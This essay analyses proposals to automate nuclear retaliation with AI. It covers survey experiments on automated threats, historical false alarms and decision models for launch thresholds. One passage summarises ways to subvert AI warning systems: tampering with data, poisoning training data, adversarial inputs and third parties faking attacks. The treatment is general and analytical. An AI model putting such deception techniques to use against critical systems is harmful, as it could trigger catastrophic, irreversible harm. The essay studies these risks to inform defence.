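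By this reasoning, the United States is unlikely to build a dead hand. A state with a small arsenal, no reliable submarines and a capital within easy reach of enemy missiles is more likely to. The Soviet leaders who ordered Perimeter had the fear that should, by the same reasoning, lead a state to automate retaliation, yet they apparently still left the final decision to an officer. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a badly frightened government may stop short of full automation.

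*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes two related motives for automation. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear losing its leaders in a sudden defeat before it can respond. And a government already losing on the battlefield may turn to nuclear threats and automate them to make them work.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their own second-strike forces, which would make automation less tempting. But a stronger force would reassure only the state that has it. New American submarines would not reassure North Korea, and better American methods of finding other countries' submarines and mobile launchers would make those countries more nervous.

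### Brinkmanship and the game of chicken

A machine that answers nuclear attacks is defensive, but a government could also program one to fire over something much less serious, such as an opponent sending aircraft to help an ally. If the opponent has a secure second strike, a threat to use nuclear weapons over such a matter is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence in the historical record that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. A common example is the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence, and India fought back.

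Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, described a way round this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A leader may be unable to make a convincing threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, but can create a risk that one will start anyway. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In brinkmanship, each side raises the shared risk until one gives in.

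Strategists often compare brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants to win, but would rather lose than crash. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. This tactic works only if the other driver sees it in time to swerve, and if both drivers try it at once, they crash.

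In a nuclear crisis, a leader can partly limit their own ability to back down by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders, putting missiles on high alert or making a public threat that would be humiliating to withdraw. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in each case somebody must still decide to launch, and may refuse. A computer will launch when its conditions are met, however terrible the consequences, unless its programmers programmed it to take them into account. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". People would still have to design the system, switch it on and, if it had an override, choose not to use the override.

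In the game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel is certain to crash unless the other driver swerves. Under Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", disaster is only possible, but it may happen even if the opponent complies. An automated retaliation system carries both dangers, since it will fire if the opponent crosses a line and might fire by mistake if the opponent doesn't.

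### When the risk of an accident helps a threat

A simple model shows how these dangers affect the target of a threat. Let *q* be the chance of a nuclear launch if the target resists and *r* the chance of an accidental launch if it complies. *D* is the loss from a nuclear war, and *B* is the value of resisting, for example of saving an ally. A target that resists can expect *B* − *qD*. A target that complies gives up *B* and can still expect to lose *rD*. Complying is therefore the better choice when

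(*q* − *r*)*D* > *B*.

If *D* is 100 and *B* is 20, the gap between *q* and *r* has to be larger than 0.20. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Who controls the launch | *q* | *r* | (*q* − *r*)*D* | Better choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 0.15 | 0.01 | 14 | Resist |
| A reliable machine | 0.60 | 0.05 | 55 | Comply |
| An accident-prone machine | 0.60 | 0.45 | 15 | Resist |

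The leader's threat fails because the target thinks a launch is unlikely. The reliable machine makes a launch much more likely if the target resists, and complying removes most of the danger. With the accident-prone machine, resisting is just as dangerous, but complying removes little of the danger. The target then does better to defend its ally, with an expected loss of 40 instead of 45, because the benefit of 20 from resisting offsets part of the expected loss from a launch.

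An accident risk that is the same whether or not the target resists weakens the threat. Let *p* be the chance that the machine fires as intended when the target resists, and *a* the chance that it fires by mistake in either case. The total chance of firing is then *r* = *a* if the target does not resist and *q* = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*) if it does. Resisting therefore raises the chance by *p*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as *a* grows. With *p* at 0.5, the increase is 0.50 if accidents never happen and only 0.15 if *a* is 0.7.

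The risk of an accident helps to coerce the target only if complying lowers that risk, which it could well do. A machine that watches for enemy aircraft may be more likely to make a mistake while they are in the air, so keeping them on the ground would reduce the danger. A believable promise to switch the machine off would do the same.

The model leaves out many possibilities, such as the target trying to destroy the machine or offering a compromise. The threatening state would also suffer in a nuclear war, and even with the reliable machine it would face a one in twenty chance of an accidental launch after getting everything it had demanded. Few gains would justify that risk, which is one reason to doubt that many leaders would make such a threat.

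### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible and more effective. They call a threat credible if people expect the threatening state to carry it out, and effective if it makes people less willing to defy that state.

All three used the same scenario. It is 2030, the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which the other NATO members have promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such strikes, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO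 did not. They also said whether they would support British missile or air strikes alongside NATO.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one of two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and the text added that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

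On average, people put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported British strikes. Fear of a mistaken launch rose by just over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that an automated threat would make people see Russia as more threatening, want higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly, but found no significant difference on any of these. They think a nuclear threat of either kind had already shifted opinion so far that automation could add little.

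In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens and milder wording. They removed the sentence saying that the computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override, and the matching sentence about Putin. Participants again rated the automated threat as more credible. They also rated it as more effective, but that difference was not statistically significant.

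The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, whom YouGov surveyed in October 2024. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The result was almost the reverse of the one in February. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a statistically significant difference. But the MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, and put the chance that Russia would carry it out at about 39 per cent in both versions. They also did not see a significantly greater risk of an accident.

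Only the 2023 survey, which used strongly worded text, therefore showed that automation made the threat both more credible and more effective. The result for MPs deserves attention because politicians are closer to such decisions than the public, but nine percentage points in a group of 117 is about ten people. Their average answer moved by only 0.18 of a point on the original seven-point scale. The automated version also included an extra public announcement by Putin and more detail about what would trigger a launch, so some of the effect may have come from the threat sounding more specific.

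The figures in Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article differ slightly from those in the paper. In the article, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would launch if the threat was automated. The paper gives 12.3 points for this in 2023, and its figure of just over 13 is for accidents. The article also mentions over 1,000 British citizens, which fits the 2024 survey and not the 2023 survey of 800 people. The 13 points may come from 2024, for which the paper's main text gives no figure, or the launch and accident results may have been mixed up. Both the article and the paper give nine points for the MPs. The article describes this as greater support for backing down, but some of the MPs may only have moved from supporting strikes to being undecided.

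The gap is too small to affect the argument. The wording of the article's summary matters more. There, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made Russia's threats more credible and more effective, which makes the results sound more consistent than they were. They correct this impression later in the article, where they report that the MPs did not find automated threats more believable and call the overall changes "meaningful but modest".

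The results also fit poorly with the model above. In 2023 the perceived chances of a deliberate launch and a mistaken one rose by about the same amount, so the gap between *q* and *r* hardly changed. Under the model, complying should have become no more attractive, yet more people wanted to comply. More MPs also wanted to comply, though neither of their estimates changed much. These are averages from a survey that was not designed to measure the model's terms, so they cannot refute it. But they suggest that people were reacting to how frightening the situation was rather than comparing the danger of resisting with the danger of giving in.

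Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, and so may have tried to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The first explanation works only if the MPs assumed that complying would make them safer, because an unpredictable machine might also fire after NATO had backed down.

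### Bluffing and proof

Respondents were told in the survey that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would probably have to decide without such confirmation, and it would have good reason to suspect a bluff. If a state can gain some leverage by claiming to have automated its missiles, it can make the claim without taking on the danger of automating them.

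A state would find it very hard to prove that its claims about an automated system were true. Schwartz and Horowitz think it highly unlikely that any government would share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Lin (2025) expects international agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems to remain daunting to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections. Proving that a system is on is about as hard as proving that it is off. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, for example, the same equipment serves both modes, and the president could switch between them after the inspectors had left.

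Even proof that the machine was on might not be enough, because the target also has to believe that the leader would not cancel the launch at the last moment. An override makes the system safer but lets the leader back down, which weakens the threat. The target must also believe that giving in will prevent a launch, or it has no reason to give in. A government would therefore have to convince its opponent that it had given up control of its nuclear weapons but that they were still well controlled.

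Many people doubt that any leader would give up control over nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a democratic leader who proposed doing so would soon lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons "not terribly likely", but treats Perimeter as a counterexample. Perimeter is a weak counterexample if, as the evidence suggests, an officer kept the final decision.

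Schwartz and Horowitz think that claims of automation may be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army. Such a leader might rather give launch authority to a machine than to a general. But the same leader could also distrust the engineers who built the machine, and would lose personal control by switching it on. The claim seems most plausible when the leader expects to lose power or be killed anyway, because the leader then has less to protect.

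A government could make its claim more convincing, without proving it, by testing the system in public, sending private messages, or announcing that the system was on. An announcement would help because the leader's reputation would suffer if it turned out to be false. A test would show only that the machine worked, not that it controlled armed missiles on a particular day. The target would look for other evidence from spies and intercepted communications, and would consider whether the stakes were high enough to justify such a risk and whether the same government had bluffed before.

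Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the target doesn't have to be certain that the machine is on. The model supports this up to a point. If the target is unsure whether it faces the leader or the reliable machine from the table, complying becomes its better choice once it thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that the machine is on. But the leader's ordinary threat was already fairly close to working in that example. If that threat had been much weaker, with a gap of only 0.02 between *q* and *r*, the target would have to put the chance at about 34 per cent. With the accident-prone machine, complying would not be worthwhile even if the target were certain that the machine was on.

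Doubt is more useful to a state that only wants to deter a surprise attack. An attacker who hopes to destroy a government before it can respond must be confident that no dead hand is running, and a vague hint may be enough to undermine that confidence. Lowther and McGiffin want the president to announce the switch to automatic mode, but a president could make the same announcement and leave the system in manual. The bluff would provide no automatic retaliation if deterrence failed, and it would lose its value if the enemy found out, but it could not cause an accidental launch.

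## False alarms, missing data and deliberate deception

Unlike a bluff, a real automatic system could start a war because a sensor failed. This is the basis of the argument from error, which has three premises:

1. Warning systems fail, and some of their failures look like an attack.
2. Nuclear attacks are so rare that nobody can train or test a system on real ones.
3. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch.

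A launch is final because crews cannot recall a ballistic missile in flight and the country it hits would probably fire back. There is plenty of evidence that warning systems fail. The shortage of real attacks to learn from is a serious problem for some early-warning tasks and a minor one for others.

### The alarm of November 1979

The best public record of false alarms comes from two American senators, who investigated the US warning system after it failed twice in one week. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers at four command posts held a conference call whenever a sensor picked up something that might be a missile. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls, plus 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, but other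 sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Less sensitive satellites would cause fewer calls but might miss a launch.

Only four events in those eighteen months went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In one case, a radar had picked up a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. In another, Soviet submarines had fired four real missiles in a training exercise. Computer errors alone caused the other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980.

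On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display looked just like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, sent President Carter an explanation, which Odom (1979) passed on within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that they were false. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers noticed the mismatch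 within a minute and concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

Other accounts are more alarming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which Brown denied. A headline in a later National Security Archive document collection states that, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That does not fit Brown's six minutes. Brown was writing to reassure a president and to suggest points to stress to Congress and the press, so his timing may be oversimplified. In all the accounts, nobody launched a nuclear weapon.

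### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next failure began at about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles and later 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The alert lasted 33 minutes.

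NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and never showed the false numbers, and Hart and Goldwater found that its staff could not see what they were sending out.

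Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. Officers in the Pentagon could also tell that the 220 reported missiles had not landed.

A program could make most of these checks. After June, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors, and software could follow the same rule. But nobody had made this a rule earlier, because nobody had expected the fault. Once the fault was known, NORAD installed a program to catch a repeat, but the program missed it when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

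*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website that reconstructs the two alarms, gives a less favourable account of the people involved. On 3 June everyone was convinced that the data were false, but the duty officer at the Pentagon still escalated the call to a threat assessment conference, which triggered the take-off of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. On 6 June Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call had ended. The post concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little when people follow checklists written by planners who expect an attack at any minute.

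Hart and Goldwater came to a more favourable conclusion, that the people had corrected the machines. Both judgements seem fair, since the officers read the evidence correctly but let the procedures run on. This did not lead to disaster because the procedures only started engines and moved aircraft, which the same officers could stop. An autonomous response system would take an irreversible step on the same kind of evidence.

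A famous story is probably about this alarm. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he was told in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls and the repeated twos in the missile numbers both fit June better.

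### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. A siren sounded, a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack. He reported a malfunction, though he later said, in a statement Horowitz and colleagues cite, that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

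Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons the satellite software did not take into account. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Physics Today notes that he also distrusted the new satellites, and that ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was good but could have been wrong, because it relied on general knowledge about why people start nuclear wars. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might begin with a handful of missiles, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers expected a large attack would have a reason to do so.

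The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is also overstated. A different report from him would not necessarily have led to a launch, because the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. But a computer that controlled the missiles and relied on those satellites alone would have launched them.

Horowitz and colleagues draw a modest design lesson from the case. The satellite had measured a flash, but the screen displayed a missile strike. Displaying "flash" would have left the interpretation to the officer, though it would have taken more time. An autonomous system has no officer to interpret the measurement, so it has to do so itself.

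### How VRYAN went wrong

The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from faulty equipment or procedures. A system can also mislead people without malfunctioning, as did VRYAN, the KGB program meant to determine when Soviet leaders needed to strike first.

According to the CIA (1997), the war scare began in 1981, when Soviet intelligence went on alert for signs of an American surprise attack and started a new programme to collect them. In its 1990 study of the episode, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that a Soviet computer model was meant to measure the balance of forces objectively. According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which quotes the board's report, the model used a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements, and Soviet leaders depended on it heavily during the war scare.

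The intelligence officers who supplied the database knew that their leaders believed the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and they tended to send in material that supported this belief. The program turned this material into numbers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that many Soviet leaders, who had trained as engineers, may have found numbers more convincing than other kinds of analysis. The numbers then reinforced the fear that had shaped the reports. When NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer in November 1983, the Soviet Union allegedly put some forces on higher readiness in case the exercise was cover for an attack.

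It is hard to know how much VRYAN added to this fear. The CIA thinks the fear was mostly genuine, and leaders who felt they were losing the Cold War might have been just as frightened without a computer. But the case suggests that a human check is not always enough. The officers of June 1980 could compare a suspicious screen with independent sensors, while Soviet leaders could check VRYAN only with the intelligence services that supplied its data.

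### No attacks to learn from

A machine learning system needs examples to learn from, but no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate that one was coming. Geist and Lohn also point to the lack of real training data.

Early warning involves at least two tasks, and this problem affects them differently. One is recognising a missile in flight. States test missiles regularly, so software can learn this task from real data, and engineers can test the software on real launches. American satellites in 1980 already compared their readings with heat signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches.

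The other task is working out what a launch, or the preparation for one, means. In March 1980 sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles, but that did not establish whether they were an attack. Intent is even harder to judge before a launch. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch under attack. Its leaders may not have decided yet, in which case sensors have no decision to detect.

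Older rule-based software has the same problem, because the experts who write its rules have never seen an attack either. Software that learns the patterns of normal military activity can flag departures from them, which could be useful to intelligence agencies. But a departure such as an unusual movement of submarines is far from being evidence of an attack.

Geist and Lohn reasonably object that simulations, war games and exercises could partly make up for the missing data, and that people suffer from the same shortage, since no president or general has experienced a nuclear attack, and neither had Petrov. But people can draw on other knowledge, such as how governments behave and why equipment breaks. A simulation contains only the attacks its designers thought of, so a program trained on it may handle those very well and anything else badly.

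### What an alarm is worth

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

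*ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*].

Suppose *a* is 1 in 1,000,000, *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the false-alarm rate is low compared with the record of the American system, in which computer errors led to two threat assessment conferences in about 550 days. The formula gives a probability of just under 1 per cent that an alarm reflects a real attack.

Over 100 million days, or about 270,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its faults were independent of the first sensor's, both sensors would detect about 98 of the attacks, and they would raise a false alarm on the same day only about once.

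| What raises the alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors together | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1 false alarm in 100 | 98 | about 100 | about 50% |

The most important case is the bottom row, where only one false alarm in a hundred strikes both sensors, yet agreement between them is worth no more than a coin toss. The United States tries to avoid such shared faults by checking its satellites against radar. This helped in 1979 and 1980, but both failures happened in the computers that combined the sensor data and passed them on. A machine that took its information from NORAD's messages would in effect have had one sensor, however many satellites and radars supplied the data.

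The result also depends heavily on *a*, the chance of an attack on a given day. In a severe crisis *a* might rise to 1 in 1,000, and the alarm from a single sensor would then be right about 91 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to take a warning more seriously during a crisis, but nobody can measure *a*, so somebody has to guess it and enter the guess into the machine. If the true figure is still 1 in 1,000,000 but a frightened government enters 1 in 1,000, the machine will assign a 91 per cent chance of being real to an alarm whose true chance is 1 per cent. VRYAN pushed Soviet leaders towards this sort of error.

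### How certain a launch would have to be

A probability of 99 per cent sounds high, but whether it justifies a launch depends on what a mistake would cost and what speed would gain. Let *P* be the probability that the attack is real. If it is not, launching costs *C*, the damage from starting a nuclear war by mistake. If it is, launching now instead of waiting brings a gain, *V*. Launching now is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

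*PV* > (1 − *P*)*C*, which means *P* > *C*/(*C* + *V*).

If *V* equals *C*, the threshold is 50 per cent. If *V* is a tenth of *C*, it is about 91 per cent, and if *V* is a thousandth of *C*, it is 99.9 per cent. At that level, even an alarm from two fully independent sensors would not be enough to reach it.

*V* is easy to overestimate. It covers only what retaliating now would achieve that retaliating later would not, such as using missiles before they are destroyed. It does not include the lives that the attack will take either way. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House staff, doubted even that benefit. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he objected that American missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that the warning systems were not good enough to show whether American missiles were under attack.

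For a state with survivable submarines, *V* is close to zero and the threshold is close to certainty. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour has a larger *V* and a lower threshold. It may also want more sensitive sensors. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about failing to notice a disarming attack than about false alarms. Sensitive sensors and a low threshold both make a mistaken launch more likely, so automation would be riskiest in the states with the strongest motive for it.

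Defenders of automatic retaliation can fairly object that this calculation starts with the alarm, when deterrence has already worked or failed. They want the machine because it would prevent the attack. By the table's figures, a machine that launched whenever a single sensor raised an alarm would start a war by mistake about once in 27 years. One that needed alarms from both sensors, with shared faults, would do so about once in a million days, which is also the example's assumed rate of enemy attack. Even if that machine deterred every attack, it would replace the attacks with equally frequent mistaken launches. If the sensors were fully independent, mistaken launches would be a hundred times rarer than attacks, and the defenders could win the argument. Their case therefore depends largely on whether engineers can rule out shared faults, and past experience gives little reason to expect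 that they can.

The argument from error is also weaker against a design like the one proposed for Perimeter, which would wait for both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A faulty 46-cent chip or sunlight on a satellite's lens would not easily produce false signs of both. The argument applies fully to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software would judge from warning data whether an attack was under way.

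### Deceiving the system on purpose

Chance faults are often easy to spot because they produce reports that make no sense, such as 220 missiles that have already landed, but an enemy sending false data would take more care to make it believable. Hart and Goldwater wondered in 1980 whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data, since the officers had seemed confused even after they knew the alarm was false.

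Geist and Lohn describe several ways to subvert an AI system used in nuclear decisions. An intruder could break into the network and change the data before the system receives it, or change the result before it reaches the display. The chip that failed in June 1980 sat between the computers that analysed the data and the people who read the results. An intruder at that point would choose more plausible numbers than the faulty chip produced, and the test scenario of November 1979 shows how convincing a simulated attack can look.

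Tampering with the training data is slower. An insider could replace some of the examples, or an enemy could plant false ones in public sources. An enemy could also corrupt the data by behaving in a misleading way for years. If a country always moves its missile launchers in a certain pattern during harmless exercises, a program may learn that the pattern is harmless, and the country can then use it to hide a real attack.

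An attacker can also deceive the system by controlling what it observes. Researchers have made programs misidentify photographs by altering the images too slightly for a person to notice. Geist and Lohn expect this to be harder with a nuclear system, whose inputs would be things like troop movements and official statements, but they think it is possible in principle. An enemy might find a combination of launches and trajectories that the program would class as safe while the missiles were in the air. Guarding the computer would not prevent such attacks, because they do not require access to the program.

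Deception also makes the middle row of the table less reassuring, because two sensors are not independent if someone is trying to fool both at once.

An enemy planning an attack would normally want to hide it rather than fake one. Faking an attack on a country with automatic retaliation would bring missiles down on the country that appeared to be responsible, so nuclear rivals have little reason to try it on each other. They might still keep causing harmless false alarms until the operators lost patience and switched the system off. Brown had a related worry in 1980, when he told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead people to ignore a real alarm.

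### Wars started by a third party

A third party would have a clearer motive for faking an attack. Strategists in the early nuclear age used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that one actor provokes between two others. A small state might hope to see its enemies destroy each other, or to drag a reluctant ally into a war. The idea long seemed far-fetched because provoking a nuclear war more or less required a nuclear weapon.

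James Johnson argues in *AI and the Bomb* that digital technology might now let a state or terrorist group without nuclear weapons spread forged recordings of a leader ordering an attack, flood social media with false reports, or interfere with warning data in a way that implicates someone else. Johnson is most concerned about such acts during a crisis, when each side already expects the worst and has little time to find out who is responsible.

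A third party could start a nuclear war by faking an attack by one state on another, though nobody has done so. It would be difficult to deceive a human government this way, because leaders can telephone each other, intelligence agencies can look for other signs of an attack, and the supposed attacker has every reason to deny it convincingly. Automation would remove most of these obstacles, because the third party would only have to produce the inputs that trigger the system once, rather than deceive many suspicious people for as long as the crisis lasts.

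A design that waits for nuclear explosions would be much harder to trick. But a group with one bomb could set off a real explosion, and doing so in the capital might also cut contact with the leadership. Whether this would trigger the system depends on how many explosions it requires, so its owner has good reason to keep that number secret and a third party has good reason to try to steal it.

### War games about hacked nuclear command

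Fear of hacking could itself cause escalation. For example, a government that thought its command system was compromised might use its weapons while it still could. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this in a series of war games with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The players acted as the leaders of a nuclear state in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command, and whether its own nuclear command was vulnerable to one.

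Teams that held a cyber weapon were more inclined to attack the enemy's nuclear forces because they were confident the weapon would work. Teams with a vulnerable command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but the vulnerability gradually encouraged them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

The players faced no real consequences, and a government might behave differently, but the finding about automation is still troubling. The teams that turned to it feared that an enemy could hack their command system, and that risk is the best reason not to let the system launch by itself. Although automating the launch protects against a hacker who wants to block an order, it makes matters worse if the hacker wants to forge one.

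### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Experts disagree about how serious these problems are, and RAND's 2017 workshops partly show why. At the first, in Santa Monica, participants imagined futures that included a large Russian lead in nuclear arms and attacks by a collapsing North Korea on its neighbours, and looked for uses of AI that might tempt a nuclear state. In San Francisco, participants, including prominent AI researchers, debated whether AI could find an enemy's missile launchers and whether it should advise leaders in a crisis. Officials from the Army, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense joined the last meeting, near Washington, to discuss what governments could do.

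Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

- **Complacents** thought the relevant tasks too hard for AI. Interpreting the signs of a nuclear attack is so broad a problem, on this view, that a computer able to do it better than people could do almost anything better than people.
- **Alarmists** thought that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it worked badly, because an enemy might believe that it worked well. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. A few had worked on earlier attempts to build one and had come away uneasy.
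- **Subversionists** concentrated on how easily an enemy can fool AI. They disagreed about the consequences. A state that can fool the enemy's tracking software may feel safer, while one that thinks it can hide a first strike from the enemy's warning software may be tempted to launch one.

These were invited discussions among about 50 people, so they show the range of opinions but not how common each was. Geist and Lohn suspected that they had too few Complacents, because the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. They also noted, anecdotally, that younger participants seemed more comfortable with letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war.

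AI has advanced a great deal since 2017, which weakens the Complacents' prediction. Their point about data has held up better, because there have been no new nuclear attacks for AI to learn from. The Subversionists' concern is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because even a capable system relies on inputs that someone else can manipulate.

### Whether machines could come to err less

People make mistakes too. They let a test scenario into NORAD's live display in 1979, and they designed a line check that looked like an attack warning. On 3 June 1980 they raised the level of an alert that none of them believed in. A machine does not panic or lose concentration. Geist and Lohn expect the most dangerous period to come just after AI takes on a new task, but they think AI would eventually make fewer errors than people and so add to stability. They also suggest that more reliable warning could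 make launch under attack less prone to accidents.

Some resistance to this idea may be prejudice. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, and lost faith in the algorithm faster than in the human after a mistake. If a warning system made fewer errors than officers, it would be foolish to reject it just because its rare errors looked more shocking.

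It is much harder to say what evidence would show this. Engineers could replay old sensor data, including the 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980, and see whether new software would have classified them correctly. That would be a fair test of whether the software recognises missiles, but it would not have revealed a bad chip in a communications link or a test scenario in a live display, because neither problem was in the sensor data. A new program could also work very well by itself and still fail as part of a command network that grew piece by piece over decades.

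Testing on the real network takes too long. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 days would therefore take 30,000 days, or 82 years, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 days would take more than 8,000 years. Simulation is much faster, but it covers only the faults that somebody has thought to simulate. Horowitz and colleagues mention eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The crossing would have been easy to test for, but evidently nobody had tested it properly.

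The same arithmetic applies to people. Nuclear missiles have been on alert since about 1960 without a mistaken launch, but 66 years without one are still compatible with a risk of up to about 4.5 per cent a year, so neither side can prove its case from the record alone. Governments do not publish the false-alarm rates of their current systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much these have improved. The public evidence of improvement after 1980 is mixed. In 1981 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, expected that changes to test procedures and message formats would prevent a repeat of the known errors. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, later GAO testimony, reported that false events had not stopped.

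Even if a machine made fewer errors than people, an officer could still check its alarms before any launch. Suppose the machine raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days. Even an officer who wrongly believed one in ten of these alarms would reduce mistaken launches from about one every 27 years to one every 270. This improvement depends on the officer having other information and being willing to use it, and automation bias could reduce the benefit. The officer would also reject some real warnings, which would do little harm if the country's nuclear forces could survive an attack but great harm if they could not.

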